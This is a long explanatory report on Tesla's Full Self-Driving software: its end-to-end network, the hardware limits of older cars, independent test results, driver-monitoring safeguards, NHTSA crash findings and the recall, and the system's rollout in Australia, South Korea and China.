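When hand-written software runs a stop sign, an engineer can look for the rule that failed, change it and check which other parts of the program use it. A network with about a billion parameters has no separate rule for stop signs, and its response depends on many parameters that also affect how it handles junctions, parked cars and pedestrians. Li listed this lack of interpretability as a disadvantage of end-to-end driving. Tesla told European regulators that the network chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which does not fit rules written for predictable, rule-based software.

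To correct a mistake, Tesla usually has to add examples or change the rewards and then retrain the network, which can affect behaviour that was fine before. According to the Star-Telegram, two employees said that each update improved some driving behaviours and made others worse. Their account doesn't show how large these setbacks were, but it fits the way such networks work. A driver therefore can't assume that a junction the car handled well last month is still safe after an update.

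Tesla's answer is to make the network produce more than driving commands. Engineers can have it mark the space that objects occupy, identify traffic lights and road edges, or explain a decision in words. It can also build a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene that engineers can view from other angles. If the car hits a kerb that is missing from the reconstruction, the problem is probably with perception.

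If the kerb is there, the cause is harder to find. The network may detect an object correctly but not give it enough weight when it steers, and its explanation in words may not describe the calculation that moved the wheel. Replaying failures is a more direct test because it measures what the new network does, but it covers only the situations that Tesla has collected or thought of. Since version 14.3.7, from August 2026, the company has also asked drivers to select a reason on the screen after they take over, as Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026) records. This can help engineers separate failures from takeovers unrelated to safety, such as a change of destination.

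### From "Beta" to "Supervised"

Musk had said that version 12 would no longer be a beta, but the first customers' release notes still called it "FSD Beta". By 6 June 2024, the notes read "FSD (Supervised)", as Tessie's *Version 2024.15.5* (2024) shows. The old label described the software as unfinished and suggested that the need for supervision would end with testing, whereas the new one describes what the driver has to do. The change did not affect the system's classification or the driver's duties, and "Full Self-Driving" stayed in the name.

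### AMCI's thousand-mile test

In September 2024, AMCI Testing (2024), a firm that evaluates cars, published one of the first large independent tests of the new software. Its drivers used versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 for more than 1,000 miles on city streets, two-lane rural highways, mountain roads and freeways. They intervened more than 75 times, about once every 13 miles. The car was a 2024 Model 3 Performance, and ArenaEV confirmed that it had HW4, so the interventions were not due to outdated hardware.

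In one case, the car ran a red light at night although its cameras had clearly detected the lights. On a winding rural road, it crossed a double yellow line towards oncoming traffic. Dnistran (2024) reported in *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* that the car also stopped at a green light while the cars in front were accelerating. AMCI also praised the car, for example for moving to the side of a narrow road to let others pass.

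AMCI did not say what counted as an intervention when it announced the result. A cautious professional may take over whenever the car seems hesitant, while an owner who knows its habits may wait. Volunteers who logged more than 14,000 miles with versions of 12.5.1 reported taking over every 31 miles, but only every 174 miles for something critical, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions*. So "one intervention every 13 miles" does not mean one narrowly avoided crash every 13 miles. The volunteers' figures have weaknesses too, because the drivers chose their own routes and decided for themselves what was critical. Tesla's own intervention data could have helped to settle the matter, but the company had refused to publish it.

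AMCI's result probably also reflects a mixture of old and new software. Tesla's release notes from July 2024, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), still described the end-to-end network as an upgrade for city streets only, so AMCI was probably testing the older program on freeways. One fault AMCI criticised, starting to change lanes only a tenth of a mile before a freeway exit, may well have come from hand-written code.

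AMCI's finding about consistency is more relevant to the new network. The car could handle the same place correctly many times and then fail there. Guy Mangiamele, who directed the tests, could not tell whether the cause was a lack of computing power, a delay or some small detail of the scene. He warned that the system seems infallible in the first five minutes, which leads to dangerous complacency. So a few successful trips are poor evidence that a driver can relax on a familiar route.

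Version 13 followed at the end of the year. Tesla said it had trained the new version with 4.2 times as much data and five times as much computing power, and had halved the time between a camera image and the car's response. Version 13 could also reverse, park and set off from a parking space. In January 2025, Musk praised volunteer data showing 724 highway miles between critical interventions with version 13.2, compared with 85 for various builds of 12.5. Fortune (2025) urged caution about his enthusiasm. The gain may be real, but the figures also cover different cars, since version 13 did not run on HW3.

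### What the older cars can run

Tesla introduced HW3 in 2019 and said it had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Some owners paid $8,000 to $15,000 for the software, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). The newer HW4 has sharper cameras and a much faster computer. The figures below come from two Chinese reports, 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了* (2026) and 网通社's *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15* (2026).

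| | HW3 | HW4 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera resolution | 1.2 megapixels | 5 megapixels |
| Memory bandwidth | 48 GB per second | 384 GB per second |
| Processor cores | 12 | 20 |
| Estimated computing power | 1 | about 5 times as much |
| Newest FSD version in December 2026 | 14 Lite | 15 |

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the computer can move data between its memory and its processors, limits the size of the network. If each parameter takes up one byte and the computer has to read all of them for every camera frame, 36 times a second, HW3 could run at most 1.3 billion parameters and HW4 at most 10.7 billion. The actual limits depend on how Tesla stores and uses the parameters, and the computer also has to move images. Still, the estimate shows why version 15, which has about 10 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, is out of reach for HW3.

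Electrek reported that Tesla began distributing v14 Lite, a reduced version 14 for HW3 cars, in June 2026, when about 4 million of those cars had been stuck on version 12.6 since early 2025. Tesla made it by distillation, training a small network that works with HW3's weaker cameras and computer to reproduce the output of the larger HW4 network. The small network keeps much of the larger one's behaviour, but it can also copy its mistakes and can't represent everything the larger one does.

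Model 3 and Model Y owners received FSD v14 Lite first, and South Korea was the first country to get it after the United States, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026). In October, Tesla extended it to older Model S and Model X cars with Intel processors. Schock (2026) reported in *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X* that on those cars it can't yet reverse, set off from Park or let the driver choose where to stop on arrival.

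Early reactions were mostly favourable. EVWire judged v14 Lite close to what HW4 owners had, and quoted an owner who found it clearly better than version 12.6.4 after an hour's drive. According to OECD's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures* (2026), other owners reported that their computers overheated or failed after the update, and some needed a replacement. Without a count of the failures, it is unclear how widespread the problem is.

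Musk acknowledged in April 2026 that HW3 can't support unsupervised driving. He promised people who had bought FSD outright a hardware upgrade or a discounted trade-in, and proposed small factories in major cities to replace the computers and cameras. Lambert noted that Tesla skipped a shareholder question about the upgrades on its October earnings call. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said a controller fault had left HW3 with an eighth of HW4's effective memory bandwidth instead of a third. Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, concluded that the retrofit was practically ruled out.

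At the same meeting, Musk agreed that HW3 owners should be able to transfer FSD to a new car and receive a discount, but he gave no amount or date. *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* (Hale, 2026) reports that Tesla's website still listed its transfer programme as having ended on 31 March. Some owners have taken their claims to court. Those who accept the offer will get a car that can run version 15, but they will still have to supervise it.

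## 2021 to 2026: how the car watches the driver

Even the newest version of the software needs a person to supervise it, and Tesla uses sensors in the cabin to check that the driver is doing so. Until 2021, it relied only on a sensor that measured torque, the twisting force a hand applies to the steering wheel. The car displayed a reminder if it detected no torque for a while. The interval changed over the years but was around 30 to 60 seconds, according to Cristovao in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y*.

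Torque is a poor measure of attention. When two hands rest evenly on opposite sides of the wheel, their torques cancel out, which may be why attentive drivers who were holding the wheel sometimes got reminders. A driver can also hold the wheel while looking at something else. In 2022, NHTSA found that drivers in many of the Autopilot crashes it was investigating had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash (Fortune, 2022).

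Tesla began using the cabin camera above the rear-view mirror to monitor drivers in May 2021, according to Basenor's *Tesla Quietly Adds Vision-Based Attention Monitoring*. Software can use the camera's images to estimate which way the driver is facing and whether their eyes are on the road. Teslarati's *Tesla's camera-based driver monitoring still inadequate, argues Consumer Reports* reports that Consumer Reports tested an early version of the monitoring with both Autopilot and FSD Beta and concluded that it failed to keep the driver's attention on the road.

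Newer versions combine the two methods. The car relies mainly on the camera when the cabin is bright enough, the driver's eyes and arms are visible and nothing covers the eyes, and otherwise mainly on torque, according to Tesla's notes for version 13.2.9 in Australia and New Zealand, reproduced in EV-Inventory's *Tesla 2026.2 Release Notes* (2026). Tesla states in its US manual that the camera keeps monitoring a driver who wears sunglasses. These statements can both be true because head position still shows that a driver has turned away, though it is probably a much weaker sign of whether the eyes are closed.

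### Warnings, strikeouts and suspensions

According to the US manual for the Model S, a driver who repeatedly looks away gets a message on the screen, which disappears once they look at the road again. If the driver ignores these messages, the warnings escalate and the system eventually shuts off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a strikeout.

After five strikeouts, Tesla suspends FSD and Autosteer for a week. It removes a strikeout after three and a half days without a new one. A driver who ignored the warnings until the system shut off, and did this once every four days, would get about 90 strikeouts a year without ever being suspended.

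The penalty used to be harsher. In version 10.6 of the beta, released in 2021, Tesla suspended access after three forced shut-offs, according to Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*. Drivers then had to wait until Tesla cleared everyone's strikes, so some waited a few days and others more than six months. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Reduces FSD Beta 'Jail' Sentence* reports that update 2022.44.30.5 reduced the wait to about two weeks.

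### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

The most detailed evidence of how Tesla drivers fail to react comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which began after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. By August 2023, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or unrelated to the crash. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal, with 14 deaths in total. The figures are from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

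For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The investigators could also reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In 78%, the driver steered just as late or not at all. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y on a rural highway in Virginia hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, killing one person. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

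The investigation shows that Tesla's monitoring failed to catch many inattentive drivers, who crashed while meeting the company's own criteria for being engaged. The percentages do not show how common inattention is among Autopilot users, because drivers who reacted in time mostly avoided a crash and are missing from the data.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use very freely. Other cars let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed lane-centring. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then turned Autosteer off but left the cruise control on, which could confuse drivers and discourage them from taking part in the driving. In 55 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off Autosteer without meaning to or noticing, and 43 of those crashes followed within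 five seconds.

NHTSA's closing summary, *EA22002 Close Resume*, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Nearly all of this evidence concerns Autopilot. The agency separately categorized 75 crashes involving FSD Beta, one of them fatal.

### The recall of two million cars, and whether it worked

After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 and acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and almost 99% of them had received its software update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

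NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the update's five parts. Tesla made the attention warnings larger on the Model 3 and Model Y and moved them higher on the screen. It tightened the checks just after a driver turns on Autopilot, and when the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs away from highways. It also introduced a one-week suspension for drivers with repeated strikeouts. To reduce confusion over which functions were on, it added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With that option, steering by hand also turns off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.

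Within five months, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It had found 20 crashes in cars with the update, including nine frontal crashes. That count doesn't show whether crashes became rarer, because it doesn't account for how many miles the cars had driven. The agency asked Tesla for the mileage and each car's record of strikes and suspensions.

When NHTSA researchers tested the cars with the cabin camera obscured, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. In cars that received the update after sale, the one-pull option was off by default, and drivers could change the setting while driving. At least part of the remedy therefore depended on drivers choosing to use it, and those who most needed it were probably the least likely to do so. Tesla had since altered the sensitivity of the extra checks made after Autopilot starts.

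The second inquiry excluded FSD, but its findings are still relevant because the US manual applies the same attention rules, warnings and strikeouts to both systems.

In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose braking tests had supported Tesla in 2021, rated the safeguards of 14 assistance systems. Its criteria included how well each system monitored the driver's eyes and hands and how quickly its warnings escalated. It rated eleven systems "poor", including Autopilot and FSD, and none "good". The institute tested Tesla software from before the December recall, so the ratings don't cover version 14 or 15.

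### Why better automation is harder to supervise

Psychologists studied this problem long before cars could steer themselves. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by 10 to 15% within the first half hour, even though they had nothing else to do and knew what to look for.

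Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested people who supervised an automated system while doing other tasks in a simple flight simulation. Participants noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. In a second experiment, participants who only had to supervise the automation were much better at noticing failures.

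The laboratory results suggest that people watch automation less closely when it performs consistently, especially when something else also needs their attention. The comparison with driving is imperfect, because the automation in the laboratory failed far more often than FSD does. Still, the results are a reason to keep phones out of drivers' hands even if the software improves.

Once a driver notices a problem, taking over also takes time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when it was not urgent. They took a median of about 4.5 seconds, or about 6 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took around 25. People would presumably react faster in an emergency, but these participants received a request to take over, and FSD can't issue one for a mistake it has not detected.

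A few seconds' delay in braking can determine whether a car stops in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph (31 metres per second) when a stationary obstacle becomes visible 156 metres ahead, five seconds before impact. A driver who starts braking after 1.5 seconds, at 7 metres per second squared, stops almost 40 metres short of the obstacle. A driver who brakes equally hard but starts after 4.5 seconds has only 16 metres left and hits it at about 62 mph.

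As the calculation at the start showed, less alert drivers can cancel out better software. If the software makes a critical error every M miles and the driver misses a share p of these errors, one goes uncorrected every M / p miles. For example, if the software makes one error per 1,000 miles, the driver misses 1 in 500, and each uncorrected error causes a crash, the car crashes every 500,000 miles.

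Inattention can offset only a limited amount of improvement in the software, because at worst the driver misses every error. If the software made one critical error every million miles, the car would crash half as often as in the example even if the driver never looked up. But until the software reaches 500,000 miles between critical errors, the driver and software together can become more dangerous as the software improves.

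How far this has happened with FSD is unknown, but some owners use it for nearly all their driving. Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco, estimated that he uses it about 95% of the time, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). His driving score in Uber's app rose from 70% to 98%. The score reflects things such as smooth braking and acceleration, so it is evidence that FSD drives smoothly. It doesn't show whether Hashimi would react in time if FSD made a mistake.

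### Hands off the wheel, and then on the phone

Tesla relaxed its rules as FSD improved. An earlier US manual required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, while the current one requires them to watch the road and be ready to take over. This change alone does not necessarily make driving more dangerous. A camera that reliably detects where someone is looking is a better safeguard than a torque sensor, and frequent reminders to tug at the wheel can annoy drivers who are already paying attention.

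Tesla has also relaxed the camera monitoring at times. According to InsideEVs, critics say a May 2025 update made the system less safe by scaling back eye tracking, though some owners had complained of too many alerts. That August, Tesla said a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and make reminders less frequent.

Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, quoted these statements in a message to Tesla in 2025. Her main concern was a new feature that offered FSD to drivers the car had detected as drowsy. One of the feature's messages read, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", according to a 2026 press release from the Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*. Topka wrote that this could encourage drivers to rely too much on the system and contradicted Tesla's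 own rule that FSD requires an attentive driver.

A tired person who would keep driving anyway may be safer with FSD steering. But the offer could also persuade someone to continue who would otherwise have stopped to rest, and the car would then depend on a supervisor it had just identified as unfit. Which effect is larger depends on how many drivers would stop after an ordinary drowsiness warning.

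At the shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said that Tesla would look at the safety statistics "within the next month or two" and then allow drivers to text, according to TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows*. On 4 December, an owner asked him on X whether version 14.2.1 already allowed texting. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", Fortune (2025) reports.

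InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving* points out that nearly all US states ban texting while driving, and about half ban any use of a handheld phone. These laws apply even if Tesla makes the camera more tolerant of phone use. Tesla's manual also still prohibits handheld devices, and states that the car will display a reminder if the camera detects one. A driver who followed Musk's advice would therefore break Tesla's instructions and, in most places, the law.

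The statistics Musk mentioned could not show that texting is safe, because they would come mainly from drivers who were supposed to be watching the road and whose corrections prevented some crashes. To estimate the effect of texting, Tesla would have to compare similar trips with and without it, and count near misses as well as crashes.

Later updates point towards stricter monitoring. In the notes for version 14.2.2.5, Tesla wrote that camera visibility could make attention monitoring more sensitive. With version 14.3, in April 2026, Tesla listed better eye tracking, including behind glasses and in changing light, as a future improvement.

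### Stricter conditions in Europe

European drivers have to meet more requirements. According to Tesla's Dutch manual, they must watch a video and pass a short quiz before using FSD for the first time, and they have to retake the quiz if they get a question wrong. The camera checks whether the driver's hands are available and whether their eyes are on the road. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but the car displays a message if they are holding something or don't have at least one hand ready. The strikeout rules are the same as in the United States.

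| | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Read and accept a warning | Also watch a video and pass a quiz |
| Eyes | On the road | On the road |
| Hands | No handheld devices | Empty, with at least one ready to take over |
| Suspension | One week after five strikeouts | One week after five strikeouts |

The RDW, which approved the system in April 2026, said that it "makes a positive contribution to road safety" when drivers use it correctly. Strict monitoring matters to this argument because it is supposed to make correct use more likely. If drivers stay as alert as they would be without FSD, they can correct the software's errors, and the software prevents some of theirs. In the earlier calculation, M would then rise while p stayed the same, so every improvement in the software would make the car safer.

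In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, asked the RDW for data on how accurately the camera detects objects in a driver's hand and how much hands-off driving slows reactions. It also asked how the RDW had assessed overconfidence after weeks or months of use. Length of use matters because a driver who has just passed a quiz is likely to be more careful than one who has gone half a year without an incident.

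ETSC also cited research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, which found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond what automatic braking and lane-departure prevention already achieve. ETSC acknowledged that the US systems studied differ from European ones, so the research can't refute the RDW's conclusion, but it is a good reason to ask for the data behind that conclusion.

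Tesla warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, also from the Dutch manual, that the system may fail to alert a driver who is inattentive or misusing it. Tesla also says that the absence of a warning does not mean it is safe to stop paying attention.

### Drivers asleep at the wheel

In 2026, NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. It also found 13 citations that California police had issued to drivers, and one owner told NBC that he sleeps while FSD is running, explaining, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away" (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). This is only one person's explanation, but the laboratory research would lead us to expect this change in behaviour.

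A video taken from a neighbouring car usually can't show which system is on, or whether the driver is only pretending to sleep. Some news reports still describe all 43 videos as showing FSD in use, while Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, referred more carefully to "Autopilot or FSD". The count also doesn't show how often drivers fall asleep, since nobody knows how many weren't filmed. Drivers also fall asleep in cars without automation, although those cars soon leave their lane.

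The videos show that the safeguards can fail. If the monitoring works as the manual describes, a sleeping driver should soon get escalating warnings, and the car should stop if the driver doesn't respond. Some drivers told NBC that they had found ways to evade the camera. Tesla prohibits devices designed to do this and can permanently disable FSD in cars where it finds them.

A small amount of unsupervised driving can make crashes much more frequent. Suppose again that the software makes one critical error per 1,000 miles and that attentive drivers miss 1 in 500. If drivers are asleep for 1% of the miles and miss every error during them, the share of errors missed rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%. A crash then occurs every 83,000 miles instead of every 500,000, and about five in six crashes happen while the driver is asleep. If better monitoring halved the time spent asleep, a crash would occur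 about every 143,000 miles. Catching a few very inattentive drivers could therefore prevent more crashes than making everyone else slightly more alert.

In September 2026, Krishnamoorthi wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes NHTSA. He asked whether the agency had tested the monitoring when something blocks the camera or hides the driver's eyes, and what findings would lead it to treat weak monitoring as a safety defect. He also asked how many crashes since January 2024 had involved inattentive or drowsy drivers using Autopilot or FSD. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that Tesla, NHTSA and the department did not immediately comment. Krishnamoorthi asked for a written response by 30 September, but no public answer appears to have followed.

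In November 2026, police in Ottawa stopped a Model Y whose driver had their eyes closed and their hands off the wheel, and fined the driver C$490. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that throughout the year, Canadian police had been catching people asleep with FSD on.

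## 2025: the system spreads beyond North America

In 2025, Tesla released FSD (Supervised) to customers in Mexico, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. It also launched a limited version in China but soon suspended it. A wide release there did not begin until 4 December 2026.

The table lists the places outside Europe where customers could use the system on 6 December 2026. Tesla counts Puerto Rico, a US territory, as a separate market. *Le FSD de Tesla envahit l'Europe en 2026* (San Vicente, 2026) dates the general US release to 2022. The software versions for Mexico, Puerto Rico, Australia and New Zealand come from release notes that EV-Inventory last updated in May 2026, so some cars there may have newer software by now.

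| Place | Open to customers since | Legal basis | Version and hardware | Main local restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2020 for selected owners, 2022 generally | Manufacturers certify their own cars | 14 or 15 on HW4, 14 Lite on HW3 | Reduced features on HW3 |
| Puerto Rico | By 2025 | US federal rules | 14 on HW4 | None known |
| Canada | By 2025 | Manufacturers certify their own cars | 14 or 15 on HW4 | None known |
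| Mexico | 2025 | Accepts cars built to US standards | 14 on HW4 | None known |
| Australia | September 2025 | Regulators cleared it in July 2025 | 13.2.9 or newer on HW4 | Starts only below 150 km/h |
| New Zealand | September 2025 | Accepts cars built to several foreign standards | 13.2.9 or newer on HW4 | Starts only below 150 km/h |
| South Korea | November 2025 | Accepts US-built cars under a trade agreement | 14 on HW4, 14 Lite on some HW3 cars | At first only Model S and Model X |
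| China | 4 December 2026, after a suspended launch in February 2025 | "Partial approval" | 14 on HW4 | Driver takes over at toll stations; no cars built before 2023 |

In October 2026, *Zehnte Ausfahrt* (Schock, 2026) counted 18 markets worldwide, ten of them in the EU. The other eight match the table's count of markets outside the EU.

### Why some countries opened quickly

Tesla could enter some countries quickly because they already allowed Level 2 systems or accepted cars certified elsewhere. Canada, like the United States, lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Mexico accepts cars that meet US safety standards. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) v14 Trial* offers the same free trial in all the North American markets.

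The first cars to receive the system in South Korea were Model S and Model X cars with HW4, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s FSD Just Went Live in Its 7th Country* (2025). Tesla probably started with these, its most expensive models, because it built them in California. South Korea has its own safety standards, but under its trade agreement with the United States it also accepts US-built cars that meet American standards. The agreement doesn't cover the cars Tesla ships to South Korea from Shanghai.

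Australian regulators cleared the system two months before its release, as Tesla North's *Tesla Begins Public Rollout of FSD (Supervised) in Australia and New Zealand* (2025) reports. New Zealand accepts vehicles built to any of several foreign standards, including Australia's.

Accepting a foreign certificate saves time because nobody has to examine the car again, so a quick launch is weak evidence that the software suits local roads. A car that meets every US standard for brakes, lights and crash protection can still drive into a bus lane in Seoul.

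### Driving on the left

Australia and New Zealand were the first countries with left-hand traffic to get the system. A network trained on American driving video has learned to keep right and to cross oncoming traffic when turning left, and both behaviors are dangerous in those countries.

The network needs examples from local roads as well as American clips. Engineers could in principle mirror the American clips to put traffic on the left, but this would reverse the writing on signs and teach the network some wrong rules. For example, most US states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping. The mirrored clips would teach the network to turn left at a red light, which Australia allows only where a sign permits it.

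Melbourne has an even less familiar rule, the hook turn. At some junctions in the city centre, a driver turning right must enter the junction from the left lane, wait near its far left corner until the lights on the cross street turn green, and then turn right across all the lanes. This manoeuvre would be a serious mistake at an ordinary junction, but here it keeps the tram tracks in the middle of the road clear.

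Drivers also have to wait for passengers to cross the road at tram stops without a platform. A bus lane may be open to cars at 2 p.m. and closed at 5 p.m., so the software has to interpret the hours on the sign as well as the road markings.

Tesla North reports that journalists who tried the system in Australia in August 2025 were impressed by how it handled city streets, roundabouts and roads without markings. The Driven, an Australian site about electric cars, tested it in Melbourne and regional Victoria. Tesla also offered test drives at its stores from 18 September, according to CarSauce's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Launches Publicly in Australia & New Zealand Effective Immediately*. Short drives like these are unlikely to include many rare situations.

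In November 2026, Justin Hilliard tested a Model Y L, a longer version of the Model Y, and found that it needed no driver input in "at least 98 per cent of situations". In CarsGuide's *'Genuinely game-changing' feature*, he also argues that no other Level 2 system in Australia compares, and that most other manufacturers should license Tesla's instead of developing their own.

Even at this percentage, the driver may have to act often. If a trip includes 50 situations, and each has a 2% chance of requiring the driver to act, the driver has to act once per trip on average, and only about 36% of trips need no help. The result also depends on the tester's definitions, as does AMCI's count of interventions.

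American test results are a poor substitute for local ones, partly because the software differs. EV-Inventory lists version 13.2.9 for Australia and New Zealand in the first half of 2026, when North American cars were already getting 14.3.2. Tesla claims on its Australian page that there are seven times fewer collisions with FSD, but it compares data from all its markets except China with an estimated US average, which can't show how the system performs on Australian roads.

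### China: data that has to stay in the country

Tesla began preparing for China years before the launch. In May 2021, it announced that it would store data from all cars sold in mainland China inside the country, and it completed a data centre in Shanghai that October, according to *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* (林, 2026). China restricts the export of such data, which can include faces, number plates and the surroundings of military sites.

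These limits make it harder to improve an end-to-end network. If the car repeatedly chooses the wrong lane at a junction in Beijing, Tesla can't simply send recordings of the mistake to the United States and add them to its training data. An AI training centre in Shanghai began operating in February 2026, which should let Tesla use Chinese recordings without exporting them. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that Tesla has also arranged to use high-definition maps from Baidu, a Chinese technology company. Tesla's engineers had earlier said that not needing such maps was an advantage of their approach.

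### A launch, a halt and a long test

On 25 February 2025, Tesla released a city-driving function to Chinese customers who had bought FSD. Fortune (2025) had reported the day before that the function would respond to traffic signals, make turns and change lanes, and that these customers had paid 64,000 yuan ($8,800). It was less advanced than the American version. Tesla began a month-long free trial in March but stopped it within days because it was still waiting for regulatory approval, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Starts Rolling Out FSD 13.2.9 in China* (2025).

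Some owners received newer software during the spring and early summer. *多名博主实测特斯拉FSD V14* (快科技, 2026) reports that one blogger, Chen Zhen (陈震), committed seven traffic violations while trying version 13. This is only one tester's experience, but it shows how unfamiliar rules can cause trouble for the driver, who remains responsible even if the software chose the lane.

Meanwhile, China's vehicle regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, was tightening its rules on assisted driving and warned manufacturers against exaggerating what their systems could do. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla begins FSD v13.2.8 rollout in China* reports that Tesla began a limited release of v13.2.8 about a week after the ministry introduced strict new rules, and that Tesla had already renamed the system.

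Regulators requested the present name, Tesla Assisted Driving, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). Reports give different dates for the change. 智通财经's *等了五年迎关键进展* (2026) puts it in May 2026, while 财新网's *特斯拉FSD在中国落地 与Space X合并暂无公开进展* (2026) puts it on 4 December. Tesla may have changed different pages at different times, since The Next Web (2026) found that Tesla's Chinese website still listed "intelligent assisted driving" in late May.

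Tesla's predictions about approval in China were repeatedly wrong. In November 2025, Musk said that the company had partial approval and expected full approval in February or March 2026. In January, he again predicted February, but Chinese state media denied it. In April, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, was aiming for the third quarter.

On 20 May 2026, Tesla listed China among ten markets where the system was "now available" (Engadget, *Tesla brings Full Self-Driving to China*). But news18a's *Tesla's Supervised FSD Undergoing Limited Gray-Scale Testing in China* described only a limited test involving about 5,000 cars, and noted that data from road tests normally has to go to the ministry for review. By 22 August, Tesla had removed China from the list on its website, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Updates FSD Supervised Support List, Removes China* (2026).

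### The release of 4 December 2026

Tesla began distributing version 14 to paying Chinese customers on the evening of 4 December. It handles city junctions, roundabouts and motorway ramps. Most owners previously had assisted driving only on highways. Version 14 can also park the car and bring it to its owner from up to 15 metres away. Tesla expects activation to take two to six weeks, so some eligible customers were probably still waiting on 6 December.

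TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) points out that the release does not establish that regulators have granted full approval. A company representative described the permission as a "partial approval", 智通财经 reports, and Musk had said a day earlier that full approval would probably come that month. It is unclear what full approval would add, but for now the system counts as Level 2 under the Chinese standard too.

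The package still costs 64,000 yuan, now about $9,500, and Tesla doesn't offer it by subscription. Tesla has stopped selling Enhanced Autopilot, which cost half as much. People who bought FSD for an HW3 car can't get the new functions through a software update, although some have been waiting for years.

AsiaOne reports that the Chinese manufacturer BYD and brands backed by Huawei had already introduced city driving assistance on a range of models. Tesla's sales in China fell by 15% in the first ten months of 2026, while overall electric car sales fell by 4.7%. The delay to Full Self-Driving may have contributed to Tesla's larger decline, but prices and new competing models could also explain it.

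### "An experienced foreign driver"

快科技 collected the impressions of several Chinese bloggers who tested version 14 on the night of its release. They praised its smooth control of the car. One found that it handled interactions with other vehicles well, rarely went wrong at very complicated junctions and could make a three-point turn. Another reported that it passed through gaps with only a few centimetres to spare.

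Most of the faults concerned local rules and road layouts:

- **Waiting areas.** At many Chinese junctions, cars turning left may move forward into a marked area and wait there for their own signal. The Tesla did not enter it.
- **Variable lanes.** Some lanes change direction of use, for instance from straight ahead to left turns. The car did not recognise them.
- **Red lights.** Chinese drivers may generally turn right at a round red light if the way is clear. The car stopped and stayed there.
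- **Bicycle lanes.** Two testers reported that the car entered lanes reserved for bicycles and other non-motorised traffic.
- **Temporary speed limits.** At a 30 km/h sign for roadworks, the car slowed to that speed at once.

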